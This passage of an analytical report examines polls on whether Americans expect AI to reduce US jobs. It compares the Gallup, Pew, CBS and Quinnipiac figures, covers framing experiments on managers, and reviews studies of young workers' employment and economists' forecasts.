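|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |

These are differences from the control group, in which 64% wanted intervention. The pessimistic statement had a much stronger effect than the optimistic one, and even the balanced statement made people more concerned. Coverage that gives equal space to hopes and fears might therefore still make the public more worried.

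The experiment doesn't show that the statements changed anyone's forecast. Before participants read anything, Battiston and colleagues asked them whether AI would reduce the number of jobs, and 66% of the control group said it would. The 12-point effect is in the reasons people wrote down afterwards. Someone who already expected job losses may have mentioned them only because the statement brought them to mind.

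The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who started out with a favorable view of automation and AI, and this one detail does match the Gallup results. Adults under 30, the age group most hopeful about jobs in 2025, also changed their views most over the following year, as one would expect if bad news mainly affects people who are still optimistic.

Battiston and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and co-authors that made the threat more personal. Workers watched videos of AI doing the most common core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for measures to restrain the technology, such as regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for traditional redistribution.

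#### Managers who watched a video

The largest effects came from an experiment on managers, reported in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2025). On November 24 and 25, 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues interviewed about 2,000 people who supervise staff in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each manager watched one of three videos, all about two minutes long. One summarized evidence that AI can displace workers, another summarized evidence that it raises productivity, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

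The displacement video reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI or argue for it at work by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of those who saw it scored below the neutral group's average. The video also reduced their inclination to hire by about 0.2 standard deviations. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, apparently because most managers already believed its message.

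These managers were unusually optimistic about jobs before they watched the videos. More than half expected AI to help workers do more, and only 13% expected it mainly to displace them. They came from Prolific, an online platform where people volunteer for studies, so they may also have been more comfortable with technology than other managers. About three-quarters of Americans already expected job losses in 2025, so a smaller share of the general public could shift toward that view.

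All of these experiments measured people's answers within the same survey, soon after they had read or watched something. In daily life, people hear about AI layoffs repeatedly, from sources they choose, and forget much of it. A six-point national rise would require a fairly strong and lasting effect. If the news had reached half of adults, it would have had to raise the share of them expecting job losses by 12 points.

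The managers' experiment also suggests how news about jobs could affect people's overall view of AI. Merritt and colleagues estimate that the displacement video worked about equally by making managers see greater risks in AI and by making them see smaller benefits. If the public reacts the same way, reports of layoffs could lead people who already expected job losses to decide that AI does more harm than good.

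## What other polls find about the country's jobs and people's own

Other pollsters also find that most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but their figures are mostly between 63% and 71%, lower than the Bentley-Gallup survey's 79%. Much of the gap comes from how they ask, especially whether people can answer that they are not sure. Far fewer workers fear for their own jobs (27% in Gallup's latest poll of workers and 30% in one by Quinnipiac University), and both figures have risen since 2025.

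### Five polls beside Gallup's

The poll closest in time is from CBS News (2026), for which YouGov began interviewing two days after Gallup finished. It found that 65% of adults expected AI to decrease the number of jobs. In late June, Pew Research Center (2026) got 71% with a question about the next 20 years. Quinnipiac University got 70% by telephone in March, and YouGov (2026) got 63% in its February poll for *The Economist*. Marist Poll's *About Two-Thirds Think AI Will Eliminate More Jobs Than It Creates* (2025) found in July 2025 that 67% thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates.

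| Poll | What AI will change | Period | Fewer | No difference | More | Unsure | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Bentley, May 2026 | Total number of jobs | 10 years | 79% | about 15% | 6% | No such option | Random panel, web |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Jobs | 20 years | 71% | 10% | 5% | 14% | Random panel, mostly web |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Job opportunities for people | None | 70% | 18% | 7% | 5% | Random telephone numbers |
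| CBS News, May 2026 | Jobs available | None | 65% | 17% | 18% | No such option | Opt-in panel, web |
| YouGov, February 2026 | Jobs available | None | 63% | 12% | 7% | about 18% | Opt-in panel, web |
| Marist Poll, July 2025 | Jobs created against jobs eliminated | None | 67% | No such option | 33% | No such option | Web |

In Pew's surveys across several countries, Americans were the third most pessimistic about AI and jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

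### Leaving out people who are not sure

Pew gives people the option of saying they are not sure, and 14% took it in 2026. Another 1% did not answer. Gallup has no such option, so the fairer comparison is with the people in Pew's poll who did make a forecast:

2026: 71 / (71 + 10 + 5) = 71 / 86 ≈ 83%

2024: 64 / (64 + 14 + 5) = 64 / 83 ≈ 77%

Gallup's figures for the same two years are 79% and 75%. Pew's figure is now slightly higher, as one would expect given the longer period it asks about.

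The calculation assumes that the unsure would split like everyone else if they had to choose, but they might not. Pew's 2026 figure would have stayed at 71% if all of them had chosen "no difference" and risen to 85% if all had chosen "fewer jobs". It would have matched Gallup's 79% if a little over half had chosen "fewer jobs". That seems plausible, so the two polls don't really conflict.

Pew's and Gallup's figures also both rose. Pew's rose seven points from August 2024 to June 2026, or between five and six points among people with an opinion, and Gallup's rose four. Pew's margin of error in 2026 was ±1.8 points. Even if its 2024 margin had been twice as wide, the margin on the change would be about four points, well below the seven-point rise.

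### Why is the CBS figure so low?

The CBS poll is harder to reconcile with Gallup's. It has no "not sure" option either, and its interviews took place within days of Gallup's, yet its figure is 14 points lower, a difference with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

The party makeup of the samples can't explain why Gallup's figure, 79%, is higher than CBS's. CBS weights its sample by how people voted in 2024 and Gallup does not, so Gallup's sample could contain too many Democrats. But only 74% of Democrats in the CBS poll expected a decrease, so no mix of parties would raise the CBS result to 79%. Even among people who called themselves liberal, the figure was 78%.

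The lack of a time limit may lower the figure a little, because some people will think only of the next year or two. But Quinnipiac's question has no time limit either, and 74% of those who gave an opinion expected a decrease.

YouGov's February poll is the most useful comparison because the same company drew the sample from the same kind of panel and also asked about the number of jobs available. Excluding the 18% who apparently had no opinion, 77% expected a decrease, 15% no effect and 9% an increase. That is almost Gallup's result, so YouGov's panel members do not seem unusually hopeful about jobs when they can decline to guess.

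| YouGov samples | Decrease | No effect | Increase | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, for *The Economist* | 63% | 12% | 7% | about 18% |
| May 2026, for CBS | 65% | 17% | 18% | No such option |

If opinion was about the same in both months, most people without a view in February would have said "increase" when they had to choose, and hardly any would have said "decrease". I see no obvious reason for uncertain people to be so optimistic. Perhaps some were in a hurry and picked "increase" because the CBS question mentions it first. People who join a panel to earn rewards may do this more often than people recruited at random. This is a guess, and to check it a pollster would have to ask both kinds of panel the same question in the same week, with and without a "not sure" option.

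Marist's result shows another effect of the answer options. Its respondents had to say whether AI will create more jobs than it eliminates or eliminate more than it creates, and 33% chose the first answer. Two months earlier, only about 8% or 9% of adults in the Bentley-Gallup survey had expected an increase in jobs, and another 18% or 19% had expected no effect. Even if everyone who expected no effect had chosen Marist's first answer, the total would have been about 27%, so Marist's 33% probably includes some people who would have told Gallup they expected a decrease. Mentioning job creation may have made them more hopeful, as it may have in the 2017 survey.

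### When opinion moved

Quinnipiac University measured a much larger rise than Gallup did. The share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share expecting more fell from 13% to 7%. If the two Quinnipiac samples were about equally precise, the gap between its 14-point rise and Gallup's six-point rise is larger than sampling error. News about hiring could affect answers about "job opportunities for people" more than answers about "the total number of jobs", but two readings from each pollster are too few to tell.

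YouGov found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, so the rise Quinnipiac found would have come either in the months before September 2025 or in the five weeks between YouGov's February poll and Quinnipiac's March one. The earlier period is much longer, and Just Capital's steady results from the fall onward also fit a shift before then. If most of the shift had happened by September 2025, the wave of AI layoffs in March and April 2026 cannot have caused it, although the layoffs could have kept opinion from recovering. This chain of inferences relies on polls with different wording, and YouGov could easily have missed a change of a few points.

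#### Polls from fall 2026

Pollsters asked about the subject again in the fall, but their questions differed too much from Gallup's to show whether the 79% has changed since May. The Axios-CivicScience index, which Berkowitz introduced at the end of October, subtracts negative from positive responses to six statements. The score was +10 for the statement that AI will lead to faster economic growth and −30.4 for the one about creating more jobs.

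The same subtraction gives −73 for Gallup's question, −66 for Pew's and −47 for the CBS poll. The index looks much less pessimistic, but a person can agree that AI will create more jobs and still think it will eliminate even more. The index began in October, so it has no trend yet.

A second Axios article, *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026), covers a survey of 5,062 adults from September 28 to October 4. The survey asked how concerned people were that those who want work cannot find it. In July 2022, 27% were very concerned, and the article describes a sharp recent increase. Brown and Rothschild suggest that fear of AI may be hurting confidence even if AI is not yet taking many jobs. But the question is about work in general, so a weaker job market unrelated to AI could produce the same answers.

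### Party and education

Gallup has not published the 2026 jobs answer by party or education, and the other polls partly fill that gap.

| Expecting AI to reduce jobs or job opportunities | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 78% | 73% | 61% |
| CBS News, May 2026 | 74% | 68% | 56% |

Democrats are 17 or 18 points more likely than Republicans to expect job losses, but majorities of both parties expect them. Gallup's sample very probably shows a similar gap.

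Graduates were slightly more likely than other adults to expect fewer opportunities, whereas in the first Bentley-Gallup wave people without a degree were 12 points more likely to expect losses. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of graduates and 68% of other adults expected fewer opportunities. Among White adults in the CBS poll, the figures were 73% and 66%. Sampling error could explain most of both gaps. White-collar and blue-collar workers also gave similar answers in the Quinnipiac poll, with 71% and 73% expecting fewer opportunities. In 2017 the blue-collar share was 11 points higher than the white-collar share. Office workers may have become as likely as factory workers to expect job cuts because AI is now known for writing and programming.

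### Are young people more pessimistic or less?

The polls differ on whether young adults are more pessimistic than older ones. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, adults under 30 are less likely to expect job losses than people aged 45 to 59, but Quinnipiac reports that Gen Z (people born from 1997 on) is the most pessimistic generation. An earlier survey by Gallup and Telescope, an organization concerned with the effects of new technology, found an even wider gap. In late 2024, 78% of young adults said AI would harm job opportunities within five years, compared with 45% of people aged 65 and older (Gallup, 2025). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a similar pattern, with 58% of all adults and 69% of those under 30 expecting AI to have a negative effect on employment and jobs over ten years.

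| Poll | Question | Youngest | Next | Middle-aged | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Bentley, 2026 | Number of jobs | 75% (18–29) | | 84% (45–59) | |
| CBS News, 2026 | Number of jobs | 57% (under 30) | 65% (30–44) | 70% (45–64) | 66% (65+) |
| Park (Pew), 2026 | Number of jobs | 73% (18–29) | 74% (30–49) | 72% (50–64) | 63% (65+) |
| Quinnipiac University, 2026 | Job opportunities | 81% (Gen Z) | 71% (Millennials) | 67% (Gen X) | 66% (Baby Boomers) |
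| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | Effect on employment | 69% (18–29) | 57% (30–49) | 60% (50–64) | 50% (65+) |
| Gallup and Telescope, 2024 | Job opportunities | 78% (young adults) | | | 45% (65+) |

Gen Z adults were between 18 and 29 when Quinnipiac interviewed them, the same ages as Gallup's youngest group. The difference between 81% and 75% is within the margin of error, which is about nine points for groups of the likely size. The two polls do disagree about middle-aged people. Gen X adults were about 45 to 61, and 67% of them expected fewer opportunities, 17 points below Gallup's figure for people aged 45 to 59. Leaving out those without an opinion raises the Gen X share only to 71%.

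#### Does the wording explain it?

Young adults are about as pessimistic as the middle-aged, or less so, in all three polls about the number of jobs. They are clearly more pessimistic than the middle-aged in the three polls about job opportunities or the effect on employment. We would expect this difference if the wording affected people's answers.

The best test comes from two web surveys of the Gallup Panel, so the type of sample cannot explain a difference between them. The Gallup-Telescope interviews ended on December 4, 2024, and the 2025 Bentley-Gallup interviews began five months later. In the first survey, 78% of young adults foresaw harm to job opportunities, while in the second, 62% of under-30s expected a decrease in the number of jobs. The difference was in the opposite direction among older people. In the first survey, 45% of those 65 and older foresaw harm to job opportunities,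 while in the second, about three-quarters of all adults over 30 expected a decrease in the number of jobs.

The first question covered five years and the second covered ten. A longer period gives AI more time to reduce employment, which could explain why older people's figure was higher in the second survey, but not why young people's was 16 points lower. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error would be about nine points.

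The two phrases mean different things to people of different ages. "Job opportunities" suggests openings for someone looking for work, which describes many 23-year-olds and few 58-year-olds. A young person may think employers will keep experienced staff and stop hiring beginners, which would make opportunities much scarcer while the total number of jobs fell only slightly. An older worker may expect the total to shrink as people retire, without thinking of that as a loss of opportunity. The word "harm" also covers worse pay and duller work.

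Wording probably doesn't explain everything. CBS asked about jobs "available", which sounds a lot like opportunities, but only 57% of its under-30s expected a decrease. They were also among the most likely to expect an increase, at 21%. If some people in opt-in panels do click on the first answer, and young members do so most, that would lower the share of under-30s expecting a decrease in the CBS poll. In 2025, Marist found that 70% of Gen Z, 54% of Millennials and 74% of the oldest group expected a net loss, a pattern that no simple account of age or wording fits.

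Pollsters have used young people's familiarity with AI to explain opposite results. In its article on the May poll, CBS News (2026) suggested that young people may be less likely to foresee job losses because they are more familiar with AI. Two months earlier, Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, pointed out that young Americans were the most familiar with AI and the least optimistic about the labor market. Familiarity can't explain the age difference well if it fits either result equally well.

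The polls agree more closely on change over time. Park reports that the share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 rose from 69% to 72%. Young adults had caught up by 2026, and had nearly done so in the Bentley-Gallup survey.

### How many workers fear for their own jobs

Gallup asks employed adults whether they worry about several things happening "to you, personally, in the near future", including their job becoming obsolete because of technology (Gallup, 2023). Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reports that the share who worried about this stayed between 13% and 17% from 2017 to 2021 and then jumped.

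| Year | Workers who worry that technology will make their job obsolete |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 13% |
| 2021 | 15% |
| 2023 | 22% |
| 2025 | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% |

The 2017 and 2025 figures come from *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a summary of Gallup's September 2026 release by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The 27% is a new high, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026) by the news agency dpa-AFX.

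In Gallup's regular poll, which used the same question in both years, the share of workers worried about losing their jobs to technology doubled from 13% in 2017 to 27% in 2026. The Northeastern-Gallup mail survey found a higher share, 23%, in fall 2017. Comparing that figure with the 27% from 2026 would wrongly suggest only a small rise.

The rise in the past year is uncertain. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone in August 2026, but only 507 were employed, so the margin of error on a one-year change is about seven points, the same as the measured rise. Quinnipiac's figures make the rise more believable. The share of workers at least somewhat concerned that AI may make their jobs obsolete rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026, and that poll included 800 workers. Sanders (2026) reported that a third Gallup poll, of employees in February 2026, also found more alarm about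 new technology replacing people's jobs.

Graduates account for much of the earlier increase. The share of college-educated workers who worried rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, according to HR Dive. By 2026 the clearest difference was by age, with 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 worried, compared with 19% of those 45 and older. People in their late forties and fifties are therefore in the less worried group, although they are the most likely to tell Gallup that the country will have fewer jobs. Many of them may expect to retire before AI can replace them.

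#### The wording matters here too

In the Annenberg center's poll, 29% of adults were worried about losing a job or having their hours reduced because of AI. Since 30% of the sample said they were not working, the share among working adults was 29 / 70, or about 41%. This figure may be so much higher than Gallup's because the question covers shorter hours as well as job loss.

The share who worry is even higher when a poll asks about the whole household. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and 37% did not worry about it at all, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). A retired mother with an adult son at home could count as worried in this poll, but Gallup would not ask her.

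Some reports leave it unclear whose jobs people had in mind. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) says about 70% of Americans were concerned that AI could replace their jobs, but its chart heading refers to AI replacing "workers". Other polls find much less worry about people's own jobs, and registered voters include many retired people, so the 70% more likely reflects concern about workers in general.

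### How people can expect fewer jobs and feel safe

In its 2025 headline, Quinnipiac contrasted the job losses Americans expected with workers' confidence about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, roughly 72% of workers expected fewer job opportunities and 30% were concerned about their own jobs, so at least about 42% expected a decline but weren't concerned about their own jobs.

These people are not necessarily contradicting themselves. Imagine a country with 100 workers, all of whom correctly believe that AI will eliminate five jobs in ten years. Twenty of them do clerical work, and each has a 20% chance of losing their job. The other 80 have a chance of 1.25% each. The expected losses are:

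(20 × 0.20) + (80 × 0.0125) = 4 + 1 = 5

A pollster would find that 100% of these workers expect fewer jobs. If people worry only when their own risk is above 10%, just 20% would say they fear for their own jobs, even though nobody has made a mistake.

Differences between the actual questions widen the gap further. Gallup's national question covers ten years, while its personal one covers the "near future". The number of jobs in the country can also fall without layoffs.

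If this explanation is right, personal fear should be higher among people whose work AI can do, and to some extent it is. In the Quinnipiac poll, 49% of white-collar workers used AI on the job, and 32% were concerned about becoming obsolete. Among blue-collar workers, 18% used AI on the job and 22% had that concern. Both groups were about equally likely to expect fewer opportunities in the country.

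It might also explain why Gen Z has the gloomiest view of the country's jobs but below-average concern about their own (26%). Only 21% of Gen Z workers used AI at work, the lowest share of any generation in the workforce. Someone who waits tables during college may feel safe in that job and still doubt that an accounting firm will hire them later.

Workers exposed to AI do not necessarily fear it, though. In a June 2026 survey, nearly half of workers with a college degree thought AI would help them with their work and improve their job, compared with only one in five workers with a high school education or less, according to Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026).

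#### Few people report having lost a job to AI

Most workers' own experience gives them little reason for alarm so far. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov ask 1,250 employed adults in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 3% said yes and 95% said no. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) also reports that about 6% had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% had earned a promotion they connected with AI.

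The survey left out unemployed people, so the 3% is too low as a measure of all job losses to AI, because it misses people who lost a job and have not found another. But Dixon notes that workers often cannot know whether AI was responsible. The layoffs that employers have publicly blamed on AI amount to less than 0.1% of the country's jobs, so many of the 3% may have blamed AI when their employer did not.

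Even if few workers have lost jobs to AI, many people whose own jobs are secure can know someone who has. If 3% of workers have lost a job to AI, someone who knows ten workers has a 26% chance of knowing at least one of them (1 − 0.97¹⁰), assuming the losses are spread at random. Berkowitz mentions a similar figure from an Axios-Generation Lab poll in August, in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had.

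#### Or are people too optimistic about themselves?

The other explanation is that workers underestimate their own risk. Triantoro commented that people seem more willing to predict a tougher market than to imagine themselves on the losing end of it. In the imaginary country, this would happen if the 20 clerical workers each thought their risk was 5% when it was really 20%. They would still predict five losses nationwide, but everyone's estimates for themselves would add up to only two:

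(20 × 0.05) + (80 × 0.0125) = 1 + 1 = 2

The mismatch between five and two would show that some people were too optimistic, but the polls cannot detect it because they record only whether people are worried. A pollster would need to ask workers how likely they are to lose their own job to AI, and how likely a typical worker in the same occupation is to lose theirs. If workers rated their own risk lower on average, they would be too optimistic about themselves, since people in an occupation cannot all be safer than average.

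Hartley and colleagues did ask for the first number. Even among workers who did not use generative AI on the job, the average was 18%, six times the share of Dixon's respondents who had lost a job to AI in the previous three and a half years. People tend to overestimate small risks, so these estimates may not mean much if taken literally. But they suggest that many workers see a real risk to their own jobs and still tell pollsters they are not worried, perhaps because they think they could find other work.

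## How the expectation compares with job figures and economists' forecasts

Total US employment was still growing in 2026, though slowly, and nobody has shown that AI has reduced it. The clearest sign of an effect is among workers in their early twenties whose occupations involve tasks AI can do, but economists disagree about how large AI's role is. Forecasts for the next ten years range from modest job growth to a loss of several million jobs.

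### How many jobs would AI have to remove?

The public's forecast could mean that AI will leave the country with fewer jobs in 2036 than in 2026 or, read more strictly, with fewer jobs than it would have had without AI, even if the total grows.

The government's ten-year projection gives a baseline. The latest edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), covers 2025 to 2035, one year earlier than the decade in Gallup's question. It has total employment growing 3.5%, from 170.3 million jobs to 176.2 million. For the total to fall instead, AI would have to remove more than all of that growth:

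176.2 million − 170.3 million = 5.9 million jobs

That is about 3.3% of the jobs projected for 2035. It is also a net figure, so if AI created four million jobs not in the projection, it would have to eliminate more than 9.9 million others.

Employment grew much faster in the previous decade, by 10.9%, or nearly 17 million jobs. AI would have had to remove almost three times as many jobs then to make the total fall. With slower growth, a smaller loss would now be enough to fulfill the simpler version of the public's forecast.

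The projection already includes some of AI's effects, so it is a less reliable guide to a future without AI. For example, it includes a loss of 752,100 office and administrative support jobs, partly because employers are adopting automation tools that include AI.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection is also poor evidence that the public is wrong. The bureau assumes full employment in 2035, so the projected number of jobs depends mainly on how many people want to work, and the projection could not show mass unemployment whatever AI does. The bureau also assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace, and it warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

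### Jobs and unemployment in late 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add about 90,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) also reports that revisions took another 78,000 jobs off the September and October figures. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, as 178,000 people left the labor force, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

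One weak month is little evidence of a decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the official report for October, explains that a monthly change must be at least about 122,000 jobs to be statistically significant. November's figure is therefore consistent with a small gain.

Employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026, which Xinhua describes as lackluster compared with previous years. But the official projection of 5.9 million new jobs in ten years works out to about 49,000 a month, so job growth has been faster than projected. The comparison is rough, because the monthly payroll figures leave out most self-employed people.

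Slow job growth can also result from a shortage of new workers. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising. From March to October the unemployment rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.3%.

From August to October, the information industry lost about 33,000 jobs, but professional and business services, which employ many office workers, had added 269,000 since October 2025. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak November figure to high interest rates and inflation.

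Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) reported in September that several analysts saw no surge in AI-related losses in the employment figures, and that *The Economist* estimated AI had created a million US jobs. But national totals can't show whether AI has eliminated jobs, because gains can offset losses.

### Young workers in occupations exposed to AI

Economists look for effects that don't show up in the totals by comparing occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with. The best-known US study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure.

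Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the three less exposed groups it grew about 10%. If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, it would have been at 110% of its starting level, and it was at 89%:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

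The decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations came from employers hiring fewer of them, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

A gap of 19% sounds large, but it affects a small part of the workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 were less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations. Employment there was 21 percentage points lower, relative to its 2022 level, than it would have been at the pace of the other occupations. As a share of all jobs in the sample, the shortfall is at most:

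0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 1.2%

Even that probably overstates the net loss. When a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a job in a shop, employment falls in one group of occupations and rises in the other, so the gap between them widens even though the number of jobs stays the same. Total employment in the sample grew about 6% over the period, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of widespread displacement across the economy.

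*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites two studies that found similar patterns elsewhere. One covers young workers in Sweden. The other found that online job postings in 110 economies fell for occupations exposed to AI, relative to other occupations, after ChatGPT's release.

### Studies that find little or no effect

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares industries within the same sector, using official workplace data through the first quarter of 2026. Since late 2022, industries more exposed to AI have neither lost more jobs at existing workplaces nor added more at new ones than less exposed industries have.

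Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found that unemployment had risen less among workers in occupations more exposed to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, which reviews this study and several others, calls the evidence inconclusive so far. In October 2025, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale also reported little disruption in the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*.

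In 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, concluded that the role of language models in young people's difficulties in finding work "appears to be limited", as quoted in *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

### Why the studies disagree

Some of these results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. If a graduate cannot find work as a programmer and waits tables instead, young people's employment in programming falls, and the ADP study would count the change. But the graduate has a job, so unemployment does not rise. Someone looking for a first job is unemployed but has no previous occupation, so a study of unemployment by occupation would miss that person too.

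Researchers also disagree about which occupations are exposed to AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven measures of exposure and finds that they differ markedly, although those published since 2021 are more alike. Some measures rate what AI could do in an occupation, and others record what people use it for. Several clerical occupations rank high on the first kind and low on the second, so one study could count clerks as exposed while another puts them in the comparison group. The choice of measure probably doesn't explain the result in the ADP data, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures and found that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13% with each one.

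Interest rates are another possible explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher borrowing costs can make companies hire less. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found that job postings in AI-exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT, and they think interest rates fit that timing better than AI does.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in another respect, such as how strongly they respond to interest rates. The gap is between workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and those in the least exposed fifth.

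| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap, although the measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. Adjusting for education halves the gap. With all three factors held constant, the remaining eight points could be due to chance.

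The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the smaller gap that remains after allowing for education is closer to AI's effect. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of that effect.

#### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office workers were more able than waiters to work from home. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed. That relative employment has since fallen about 30 points. Roughly 13 points of the fall had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

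A simple return to normal would have ended in 2022, so it cannot explain the later decline. But Frank and colleagues (2026) also found that conditions in exposed occupations were worsening before ChatGPT existed, and whatever started that decline could have continued alongside AI.

#### ADP's customers and the rest of the country

The most serious doubt is whether the result holds outside ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. The 95% interval for the smaller figure runs from 5.5 points to 1.1 points in the other direction, so there may have been no national gap by 2024. The comparison leaves out the last year and a half, when the ADP gap widened.

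In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to revisions to the census survey's weights. They do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

The ADP sample also has few small firms, and the main analysis follows only firms that existed throughout the period, so it would miss jobs at new companies. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* reports that Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found about 20% more startups in industries with greater exposure to AI, along with net job growth. A hiring freeze at an existing company affects payrolls at once, while a new company may take years to hire many people. Early data can therefore make AI's net effect on jobs look worse than it turns out to be.

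Together, these studies make it likely that something has reduced hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, and AI is plausibly part of the cause. They provide no good evidence that AI has reduced the total number of jobs.

### What economists and forecasters expect

Few surveys of experts use Gallup's question. The closest match is a set of forecasts on Metaculus, a website that lets anyone make predictions and scores them for accuracy. The median forecast in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* was that total US employment would be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035.

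A 4% loss from the official count of 170.3 million jobs is 6.8 million jobs. It would leave the country with nearly 13 million fewer jobs than the government projects. Because the median is below zero, the typical forecaster thinks a decline is more likely than not, which is the answer most of the public gave Gallup. Metaculus's question does not mention AI, but Metaculus attributes most of the expected decline to it, based on participants' explanations and the growth in the official projection.

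Economists are less sure than the public that AI will reduce jobs. In May 2026, the month of Gallup's survey, the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center asked its panel of US economists whether AI would substantially increase unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* reports that, with answers weighted by confidence, 9% agreed, 25% disagreed and almost two-thirds were uncertain. A panelist could expect AI to reduce the number of jobs slightly and still disagree, because the question was about a substantial rise in unemployment.

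In mid-2026, the job site Indeed surveyed a panel of economists about only the next year. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on US employment, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. They did not expect a large change, since their average unemployment forecast rose only from 4.29% in July 2026 to 4.38% in June 2027.

The most detailed forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected labor force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, to decline only slightly by 2030, in line with the aging of the population.

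Many people in the general public apparently give a modest number when they have to choose one, which fits the possibility that many of Gallup's 79% expect a fairly small loss.

Economists were much gloomier about a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI outperforms people at many tasks by 2030 and robots can do nearly all industrial work. The median economist expected labor force participation in that scenario to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. AI would account for about half of the decline by 2050, or ten million jobs.

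In this scenario, there would probably be fewer jobs in 2030 than in 2026. Participation was 61.9% in October 2026, so the adult population would have to grow by almost 5% to keep the labor force the same size. At October's rate, it would grow by about 2% in four years.

Economists put the chance of rapid progress at 14% on average, but they were surveyed before the fall of 2026, when forecasters began to expect AI to gain abilities sooner. Economists would probably give a higher chance today, which would lower their employment forecasts.

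| Group | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| US adults (Gallup) | Effect of AI on the number of US jobs over ten years | 79% expect a decrease |
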